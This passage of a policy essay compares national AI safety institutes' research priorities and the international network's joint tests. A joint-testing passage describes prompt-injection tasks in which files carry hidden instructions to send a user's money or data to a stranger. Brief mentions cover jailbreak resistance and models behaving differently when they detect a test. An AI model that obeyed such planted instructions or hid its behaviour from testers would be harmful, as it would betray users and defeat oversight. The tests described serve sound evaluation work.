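A list of risks is much less than a research programme, though. The institute's legal mandate, quoted in its slides (Korea AI Safety Institute, 2025), is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks, which could cover almost any topic. One of its main projects is a map of AI risks sorted by cause, stage and actor, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and the Korea Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute join forces*. It also works with LG and other Korean companies on managing AI risks, but Kim told Asia Business Daily, in *AI Safety Research Director*,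 that the institute would not publish its evaluation results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of its testing concerns loss of control.

Kim himself has emphasized misuse. In October 2025 he told Yoo that institutes worldwide were shifting their focus from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He planned to spend a sharply higher 2026 budget on more testing capacity.

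France offers weaker evidence that staff backgrounds shaped research priorities, because INESIA has little staff of its own. It coordinates existing bodies, including the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Inria and LNE had already set up a joint AI evaluation centre in 2024 to develop new tests and hold regular evaluation campaigns, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The French government asked INESIA to analyse risks to national security, support regulation, and evaluate models' performance and reliability. A testing laboratory and a cybersecurity agency would have done much of this work anyway. Araujo and colleagues also noted that France prioritised innovation over safety in its approach to AI, a political choice that did not come from LNE's researchers.

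### Canada and Yoshua Bengio

Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department and pays for research in two ways. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government requests, and CIFAR received C$27 million of the institute's C$50 million budget to fund independent academic research. The directors of the CIFAR programme are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a professor of health law at the Université de Montréal.

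Papernot and Régis said they would start with known and emerging risks and leave existential risk for later, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Their examples of near-term risks included deepfakes, privacy, bias and discrimination. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, describes a wider official mandate that includes impersonation and fraud but also systems that may "hinder human oversight". Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* urged a narrower focus on global catastrophic risks, such as loss of control.

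Yoshua Bengio's role makes Canada hard to classify. He does not run the programme, but he has a lot of influence over it. The programme used the international report he chairs as its first guide to research priorities, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). He also chairs a government advisory group that works with the institute on those priorities, and he received one of its first grants. But he founded Mila, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, and was famous for deep learning long before he began to warn about catastrophe, so he did not enter Canadian AI policy through the safety community. A Canadian government with no interest in loss of control would probably still have asked him for advice.

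The grants show what this mixed leadership paid for. By March 2026 the CIFAR programme had announced 24 projects:

- Eleven concern social harms, such as misinformation, political persuasion, privacy and bias.
- Eight concern alignment or the control of AI agents.
- Four concern reliability, for example in automated chemistry laboratories.
- One concerns attacks that get past a model's safeguards.

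The two largest grants, of C$700,000 each, went to social projects. One team is working on bias against dialects and the other on fake evidence in court (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). In March 2026 the programme added eight projects from the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One is developing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI, and another is testing whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions.

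The alignment projects are close to the safety community's usual subjects. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports that Bengio is developing a monitor for AI agents and that Gillian Hadfield is using debate to improve how agents reason about social rules. Geoffrey Irving also studied debate, but he relied on complexity theory, while Hadfield draws on economics and political science.

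Some of this sorting is debatable. One project uses voting theory to align models with the values of a whole community, which could count as alignment or as social research. Four of the eight alignment projects came through the Alignment Project, whose subject Britain had set. The other four were among the 20 projects that Canada chose through its own calls. The UK institute's Systemic Safety Grants also funded 20 projects, none of which had "bias" or "discrimination" in its title.

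The institute's grants understate Canada's interest in loss of control. In September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada was investing C$150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI, three times the institute's original five-year budget, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). Papernot and Régis can more easily study dialects and court evidence if the government pays for research on dangerous AI elsewhere.

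### Singapore and its research consensus

Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which it had opened in 2022 with S$50 million. The centre operates from Nanyang Technological University under Lam Kwok Yan, a professor of cybersecurity. Its government sponsor is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industry. The Centre for Future Generations lists the Singapore institute's research areas as testing, safe design, and ways to show where AI-generated content came from.

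Singapore's testing grew out of business needs. IMDA had already developed AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Singapore has also taken a strong interest in language and culture. It helped lead joint tests of how models behave in different languages, and IMDA runs a contest in which people from several Asian countries try to make chatbots produce harmful or biased answers.

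In April 2025, however, Singapore hosted a conference with very different priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out two weeks later. It sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control. "Control" means monitoring any finished AI system and stepping in when necessary, which is broader than British research on AI control. The document also has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control and treats alignment as part of developing a trustworthy system, but it has no separate section on bias.

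Much of this reflects who wrote the paper. The eight-member committee that prepared the draft included Bengio; Stuart Russell, founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI; and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark also coordinated the writing with two other safety researchers, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, and two IMDA officials, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee. They drew on existing research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK institute, among others. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Malo Bourgon of MIRI were among the contributors.

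Singapore held a second conference in May 2026 and published a new edition in July. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers again, joined by Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Lee was the only IMDA official on the 14-member steering committee, which also included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. The writers moved society's ability to cope with AI failures into a separate fourth area. They also called for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

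The 2026 edition also sorts its priorities into seven policy areas. These include loss of control and two areas that concern harms to ordinary users, child safety and consumer protection, but not discrimination. A companion document sets out ten principles for companies using AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. These principles are much closer to IMDA's usual work.

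The consensus is therefore fairly good evidence that a document's authors influence its priorities, but poor evidence of what Singapore's own institute wants to study. IMDA's staff produced a toolkit for checking fairness, while a group in which safety researchers did much of the writing produced a list that emphasised alignment and loss of control. The comparison is imperfect because the consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, which favoured the safety researchers' subjects. IMDA also helped organise the conference, so it presumably expected something like this result.

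### How much could be due to staff

The ratings in the table are rough judgements from published plans, grants and results up to 2026.

| Institute | Bias, language and culture | Misuse | Reliability | Autonomy or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | High | Low, but rising | High | Low |
| Singapore | High | Medium | High | Low in its own testing, high in the consensus |
| South Korea | Medium | High | Medium | Medium, mostly as a listed risk |
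| Canada | High | Low in grants | Medium | Medium |
| France | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| UK, for comparison | Low | High | Low | High |

Most of the pattern fits the idea that staff backgrounds shape research priorities. The UK institute has done the most work on loss of control, and four of the other five have paid more attention than the UK institute to bias, language and culture. But the institutes also differ in many ways other than their staff.

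Money and access to models explain part of the gap. An institute with 30 people cannot run Britain's programme of tests, and the UK institute can also test some models before release. Japan signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but its main terms cover sharing information and developing tests and do not include early access. These limits matter much less for alignment theory. The four people who wrote the UK institute's safety case based on debate did not need an unreleased model, and Japan or South Korea could have afforded a team of that size.

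Industrial policy better explains the work on reliability. Japan wants to sell robots, and Kim presented the Korean institute as a way to help domestic AI companies compete abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. A government with such aims would ask for guides and certification, and would sensibly hire someone like Murakami to oversee them. Because of this selection problem, staff backgrounds may reflect an institute's priorities rather than explain them.

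Imitating Britain has the opposite effect, because it makes the institutes look more alike than they would if only their staff had shaped them. South Korea's list of risks resembles Britain's, and half of Canada's alignment projects came from a British scheme. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Without the British example, these institutes might have paid even less attention to loss of control, so the table could understate the effect of staff.

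South Korea's case suggests that a government does not need safety researchers to put loss of control on an institute's agenda, but it does seem to need them to build a substantial alignment programme. Of these six institutes, only the British and Canadian ones have clearly funded several alignment projects, and both had a prominent safety researcher close to the people setting priorities. Staff and advisers could therefore explain most of Britain's unusual depth in alignment research, but probably only a small part of its general interest in autonomy.

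Canada and Britain before February 2025 offer the most useful comparison on bias. Both institutes had official permission to study discrimination as well as loss of control. Papernot and Régis named discrimination among their first concerns and later funded a large project on dialects, while the UK institute did little work on discrimination. Different staff could explain some of this difference, but so could Canada's decision to work through universities, where researchers already studied these subjects and had no frontier models to test.

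## Joint priorities in the International Network

Staff, money, industrial policy and the British example all influenced the agendas of individual institutes. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ten of these bodies had to choose research topics together. They ranged from the UK institute, which had recruited from the safety community, to institutes led by cybersecurity professors and an EU office that enforces a law. The UK institute was well placed to spread its priorities. Rachovitsa called it the only well-resourced institute and noted that it led or co-led many of the network's activities.

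### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the signatories set no specific goals and wrote only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinating research and developing tests together, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Italy and Germany signed the statement but were not among the first members.

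Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to work towards agreement on companies' safety frameworks, which METR had promoted. Doing so would have brought the network close to the safety community's agenda.

Members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US as the first chair. They chose three subjects: synthetic content (text, images, audio and video made by AI), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. They also adopted a mission statement that, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, stresses cultural and linguistic diversity and sharing AI's benefits with countries "at all stages of development". Its four accompanying priorities were research, best practices for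 testing, common ways of interpreting results, and inclusion, all of which a government could agree to without taking a position on which dangers mattered most.

### Synthetic content and risk assessment

Synthetic content attracted most of the money. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on it, counting only the first year of South Korea's commitment. South Korea pledged the most, $7.2 million over four years. The American aid agency USAID pledged $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Britain isn't on NIST's list of donors.

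According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), Australia and Canada led a joint research agenda that members published in July 2025. The agenda covers sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, fraud and impersonation, and the loss of public trust in information. Parts of it would suit a researcher from the bias tradition. Members cited early evidence that detection tools are more likely to flag English essays as AI-generated when second-language learners wrote them, and asked for studies of how labelling AI content affects media outside rich countries.

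The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' non-binding *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* lists nine supporters, every member except the US. The US had chaired the meeting where the work began and had published its own guidance on synthetic content that week. Members gave no reason for the omission, but the US changed presidents between the meeting and the agenda's publication.

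The EU's AI Office and the UK jointly coordinated the work on risk assessment, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The AI Office had a practical reason to want this work because it had to produce a code of practice by May 2025 on how developers should assess "systemic" risks under the AI Act. CSIS thought the office might draw on the network's work for the code.

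In the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The statement includes priorities of both research traditions. Assessors can decide in advance how much risk is tolerable and which precautions should follow, much as AI companies do in their safety frameworks. They should also consider existing harms, consult social scientists and include people whom a system may directly affect.

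The network's ten members named neither loss of control nor bias among their joint priorities, although the Centre for Future Generations reported that the British, American, Japanese and EU bodies had each expressed concern about loss of control. The members also set no risk thresholds. Governments at Seoul had agreed to develop shared thresholds, which the Centre expected them to confirm in Paris in February 2025. Each member also kept the right to assess risks in its own way.

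### The joint tests

The network published three joint tests in its first year.

| Published | Leaders | Models | Languages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyber | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; Mistral Large for cyber | Ten; English, Japanese and Korean for cyber | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks; cyberattacks |
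| July 2025 | Singapore; UK for cyber | Two agents and two judges; two further agents for cyber, all unnamed | Nine, outside the cyber tests | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud; cyberattacks |

In the 2024 trial run, members knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to find out whether different institutes would get the same result. At first they did not. On the mathematics problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, the British at 94.8% and the Americans at 96.4%. The three teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract its final answers. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score for the model rose to 96.2%.

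The gap was wider on reading comprehension, where some questions had no answer and the model could go wrong by inventing one. The teams used a score that combines precision (how much of what the model answers is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Americans, who had spent more time refining their instructions to the model, got 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for Singapore and 73.3% for the British. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members also reported that the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

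For the February 2025 exercise, members produced 6,000 translated prompts to test whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. An institute that relied on automatic grading could think a model was equally safe in every language when it was not. For the cyber tests, the UK ran a public set of challenges and one that France had developed, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the US only with input and analysis on the cyber tests.

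By July 2025 the network had turned to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part. The testers collected 158 tasks in English, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them into eight languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the rest nobody meant any harm. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instructions, or noticed the danger and left out the password.

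The agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Overall, agents did slightly better in English than in other languages, but not for every model and type of risk. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. The exercise was small, so these figures are only a rough guide to how safe agents are.

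The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests. They found that doubling the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the testing environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the agents may have been more capable than their scores indicated.

The tests with innocent requests brought the network a little closer to studying loss of control, because an agent could do damage that nobody had intended. But Singapore's team chose its subjects because criminals were already using AI for phishing, and because people were beginning to give personal assistants and customer service agents access to private information. The testers did not examine whether an agent would resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

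Two of the people credited in the report, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, had also helped to coordinate the Singapore Consensus a few months earlier. The Singapore Consensus, which they prepared with several prominent safety researchers, had a separate section on loss of control, but the joint test they prepared with other governments did not. Although the two projects had different purposes, the contrast suggests that an official's own background matters less than who they work with.

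### From safety to measurement

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded that American officials attended the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, but the US did not take part in the test published there. In December the US institute, by then called CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego, where they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described a change of focus as well as name.

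The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not name the member that proposed it. The Trump administration is an obvious candidate because it had removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June, but the British government had done the same in February. The word "measurement" also suited NIST's scientists.

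The US had made its position clearer by February 2026. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), officials said they took part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. They added that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. The network's new focus on measurement probably helped keep the US in it, since an administration hostile to talk of safety could still support that work.

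That month members published eight points of agreement, most of them about sound method, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. Only one, that testers should consider different languages and cultures, was about who might be worse off. Members did not agree on whether tests should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm, even though they had made risk assessment one of their three subjects in 2024. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question, along with what testers should put first when money is short. Some of the hesitation about risk models was reasonable, because not every test is meant to measure a risk, but it shows how far the network had moved from deciding which harms to prevent.

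In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside testers who use existing tests of what models can do. Members left out tests of agents and safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps its users. They also left out propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave, and so excluded most of what an alignment researcher would want to know. The guide's hiring example is about whether an employer would rather avoid missing strong candidates or filter out weak ones, and does not mention discrimination.

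In mid-2026, the network still had the same ten members but a much narrower job. Its next task was to produce further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Common ground and national priorities

The topics missing from the joint tests are poor evidence of the members' priorities. The British and American institutes both treated chemical and biological weapons as a main subject, but none of the joint tests covered them. Ten governments cannot easily share such tests without increasing the risk of a leak, and in a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute recommended withholding sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks. The absence of loss of control from the joint work therefore does not show that the other members had rejected it as a priority, and the same is true of bias.

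The UK, Singapore and the EU each took on a subject close to their work at home, so national priorities survived within the limits of what everyone could accept. The UK led the cyber tests twice. Singapore, whose government already tested chatbots in several Asian languages, led the work on languages and then on fraud and leaks. The EU coordinated the work on risk assessment, which it needed for its own law.

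Language was an especially convenient subject for joint work because a small institute with little money could still contribute native speakers. NIST's Generative AI Profile had classed worse performance in some languages as harmful bias, so by that definition the network spent much of its first year on a form of bias. Members did not go on to compare how models treat men and women, or different ethnic groups.

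The UK institute's staff clearly influenced the network's methods. Members used Inspect, the institute's testing software, for the cyber tests in February 2025, and the 2026 guide relies on a British procedure for getting the best performance out of a model, in which testers experiment on one part of the data and keep another part hidden until the final run. The guide also includes a warning that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a long-standing concern of the institute's control and alignment researchers. But CAISI had worked with the British on finding such behaviour in test records, and anyone who tests models has reason to worry about it.

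The network's joint work does not cover debate, safety cases or autonomous replication, the subjects most closely tied to the UK institute's recruits. The institute's staff may never have proposed them. They sought foreign partners for alignment research through the Alignment Project, which needed only those partners who were interested, whereas a joint priority in the network needed the agreement of governments that had no alignment researchers to advise them.

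## Who evaluates bias and social harms

The international network left most testing for discrimination to national bodies. Critics of the institutes suspect that staff who feared catastrophe displaced this work. Those staff could have displaced it only if governments were already doing a good deal of it, or would have done so without them.

### British work on bias before the institute

The British government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise on data and AI. In 2020 it published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions in recruitment, finance, policing and local government. The centre could not force a company to open its systems to inspection.

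In June 2023, days before Hogarth's appointment to the AI taskforce, CDEI was planning a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. Its *Fairness Innovation Challenge call for use cases* (2023) described three obstacles. Organisations often lacked the demographic data needed to detect bias, had trouble choosing among many statistical measures of it, and had to make sure that any correction was ethical and legal in Britain. These are mostly problems for an employer or a hospital using a particular system, and a laboratory that tests frontier models could do little about the missing data or the law.

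The technology department, DSIT, opened the competition in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It offered up to £400,000 in total and expected to support up to three projects. The Open University, one of the winners, reported that the government funded four of the 75 entries. These covered higher education, healthcare, finance and recruitment, and shared just over £465,000, according to Electronic Specifier's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced*. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the £100 million ministers had promised the taskforce, and less than half the maximum for a single grant from the Alignment Project.

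The competition's budget was tiny, but the taskforce did not reduce it. DSIT launched the competition while the taskforce was growing, then spent more on it than planned. Ministers could not have paid for the taskforce by cutting such a small scheme.

Bias experts may have lost influence rather than money. In September 2023 the government closed the CDEI's independent advisory board, the same month it announced an advisory board for the taskforce. Specialists in data ethics lost a formal route to ministers just as safety researchers and security officials gained one. In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which emphasises helping organisations use AI. The government did not link its decisions about the two boards, but their timing is some of the best British evidence that safety and security staff displaced bias experts.

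DSIT described the competition's 2023 call as a "first round" but does not appear to have held a second. Its work on checking AI systems, known as assurance, has received more funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention an £11 million fund for new assurance technology, over 20 times the cost of the fairness competition. But assurance covers every kind of risk, so only part of that money is likely to go to work on discrimination.

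### The powers of the British regulators

According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were partners in the competition. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2024), a medical research centre in London, reported that the two regulators would help the winners comply with the law.

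The information commissioner and the equality commission both have powers that the AI institute lacks. Under data protection law, the information commissioner can order organisations that use personal data unfairly to stop using it, or fine them up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The equality commission can investigate an employer or public body under the Equality Act 2010 and support victims in court. If a recruitment program rejects more women than men, the commission can take action against the employer, whereas the AI institute could only tell the developer what it had found.

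The division-of-labour reply to the critics rests on these powers. The UK government promised in the founding paper that the institute would work with existing organisations to avoid duplication, so leaving discrimination to bodies that could punish it fit the original plan.

The reply assumes that the regulators can do the job. The equality commission has about £17 million a year to cover every kind of discrimination, most of it unrelated to AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulators. One of its examples was the use of AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

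The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks. This is a serious problem because regulators mainly deal with the employers or hospitals that use the system, while the AI institute deals with the developer but no longer works on bias. Nobody has clear responsibility for testing a general-purpose model for discrimination before thousands of organisations build on it. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator to close such gaps.

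### The institute's own tests for bias

The institute did test for bias at the beginning. Its researchers prepared two demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, and its February 2024 evaluation plan describes them (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

One study repeated earlier research on stereotypes in AI-generated images. It gave the same prompts to a wider range of newer models and kept the first 12 images from each. The images had improved but still showed stereotypes. Some models generated mostly non-white faces for the prompt "a poor white person".

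For the other test, which was new, the researchers invented teenagers with different hobbies, personalities and favourite subjects, and had a chatbot play a friend who recommends a career. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%.

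This is a good design, because any consistent difference in the advice must come from the one detail that changed, and the researchers could relate that difference to future earnings. But they published figures for only one example, and they described the summit demonstrations as a way to inform a broad audience rather than as robust research.

In the same plan, the institute said its future work on social impacts would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. The institute therefore began to move away from bias a year before Kyle ruled it out, which suggests that its staff or managers chose to do so.

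Personnel also changed at this time. In October 2023 the taskforce had announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director. She had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and was a prominent member of the bias tradition. In February 2024 Hogarth reported that Chowdhury would not continue in the role, partly to concentrate on other projects, and announced Summerfield's appointment.

Under the same government and mandate, the British institute lost Chowdhury, a director who specialised in bias, appointed Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, and turned its social research towards psychology. This is the closest the British case comes to a natural experiment. But the plan for that research came out four days after Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment, so the institute may have chosen him because it already wanted that kind of work. Chowdhury also left too early to show what she would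 have done.

Even if Summerfield caused the change, it would be a poor example of the safety community's influence. He came from Oxford University rather than a safety organisation, although he had worked with DeepMind since its early days. An institute can neglect discrimination because its social scientists are interested in other subjects, even if no one from the safety community objects to studying it.

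### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The team's best-known work is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in December. It reports three experiments with more than 76,000 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Five of the ten researchers, including Summerfield, worked at the institute.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model, and then rated it again. The model had instructions to argue for a particular position, using one of eight strategies such as storytelling, moral arguments or a focus on facts. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

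persuasive effect = average final opinion after persuasion − average final opinion in the control group

The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The table shows how much different changes added to the effect.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
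|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it had written | 3.60 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The result on choosing among replies matters most for security. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, as much as that of a far larger commercial model. So a campaign or hostile government would not need the best AI system to persuade people.

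The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When told to focus on facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that this does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones, and that people may not choose to have such long political conversations outside an experiment.

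The study also came close to the subject the institute had dropped. To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models details such as a participant's age, gender and politics. With the same skills and participants, they could have run a similar experiment to measure whether a model gives worse information to some groups than to others, much as the career test did.

Research on persuasion has continued. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found AI more persuasive than the experts.

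Emotional reliance became the team's other major subject. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to befriend their users. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by a measured amount, as a drug trial varies the dose. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

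At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points, but users of the warmer versions had become more attached and were sadder when conversations ended. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their mental or social wellbeing. A company that trains its chatbot on users' first impressions could therefore make it more habit-forming without improving their wellbeing. That is a consumer harm, so the claim that the institute ignored such harms is too broad.

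The AI Security Institute (AISI) covered both subjects in its December 2025 trends report, along with the use of AI agents in finance. It said it studied social impacts closely tied to progress in AI capabilities and left out more diffuse economic and environmental effects. AISI's research agenda similarly prioritises risks that the most advanced capabilities make much worse.

This rule tends to exclude bias no matter who applies it, because discrimination can do great harm without getting worse as models improve. Models become more persuasive as they grow, but the institute's own image test had found stereotypes in both old and new models. The rule is reasonable for a body that exists to study frontier AI, although the institute's staff presumably helped to write it.

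The AI Security Institute continued its social research after adopting a security framing. In October 2026 it was advertising for an engineering lead for its Human Influence team. It had more than 100 technical staff by then, but it does not publish how many work on social impacts.

### NIST's measurements of bias

American work on bias had a stronger technical base. In December 2019, NIST researchers reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. They measured false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. In tests comparing pairs of photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did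 not show this gap for East Asian faces, which suggests the training data was partly responsible.

NIST's measurement scientists tested face recognition algorithms for bias as part of their ordinary work, years before the safety institute existed. Face recognition suited them because every comparison has a correct answer. NIST has since made the tests a continuing programme, and developers can submit new algorithms to it.

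NIST's 2022 guidance on bias is broader. It distinguishes statistical bias in data and algorithms from human bias in how people use a system and systemic bias in institutions. A hiring program could have equal error rates for men and women and still harm women if managers ignored only its recommendations to hire women. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST cannot punish organisations that discriminate.

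In May 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA, which is unrelated to the British research funder of the same name. The programme tests a system in three stages. Researchers check what the model can do, testers try to make it misbehave, and ordinary people use it in realistic conditions. In one pilot task, a chatbot had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting confidential information. The third stage could reveal social harms that a laboratory test would miss, though ARIA was not specifically about discrimination. NIST published a report on the pilot in late 2025.

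ARIA is evidence against displacement in the US. NIST started it three months after Raimondo named the safety institute's first leaders and intended its results to support the institute's testing.

### The American instructions of 2025

The larger change came from the Trump administration. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to the safety institute's outside partners. In the earlier version, NIST had encouraged partners to help find and correct discrimination based on gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it wanted and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

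The instruction also removed "AI safety", so it is unlikely to have come from safety researchers trying to push bias off the agenda. Politicians had come to associate both terms with their opponents.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires government agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that can distort a model's answers. In December the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these requirements into contracts. The government was still concerned about bias, but it now meant political slant rather than unequal treatment.

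Another order weakened the argument that other federal agencies could deal with discrimination. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another and no one has to prove intent. Most complaints about algorithms are of this kind, because programs don't have intentions. Federal agencies kept their legal powers over discrimination, but Trump had told them to make little use of some of the most relevant ones. States and private individuals could still sue.

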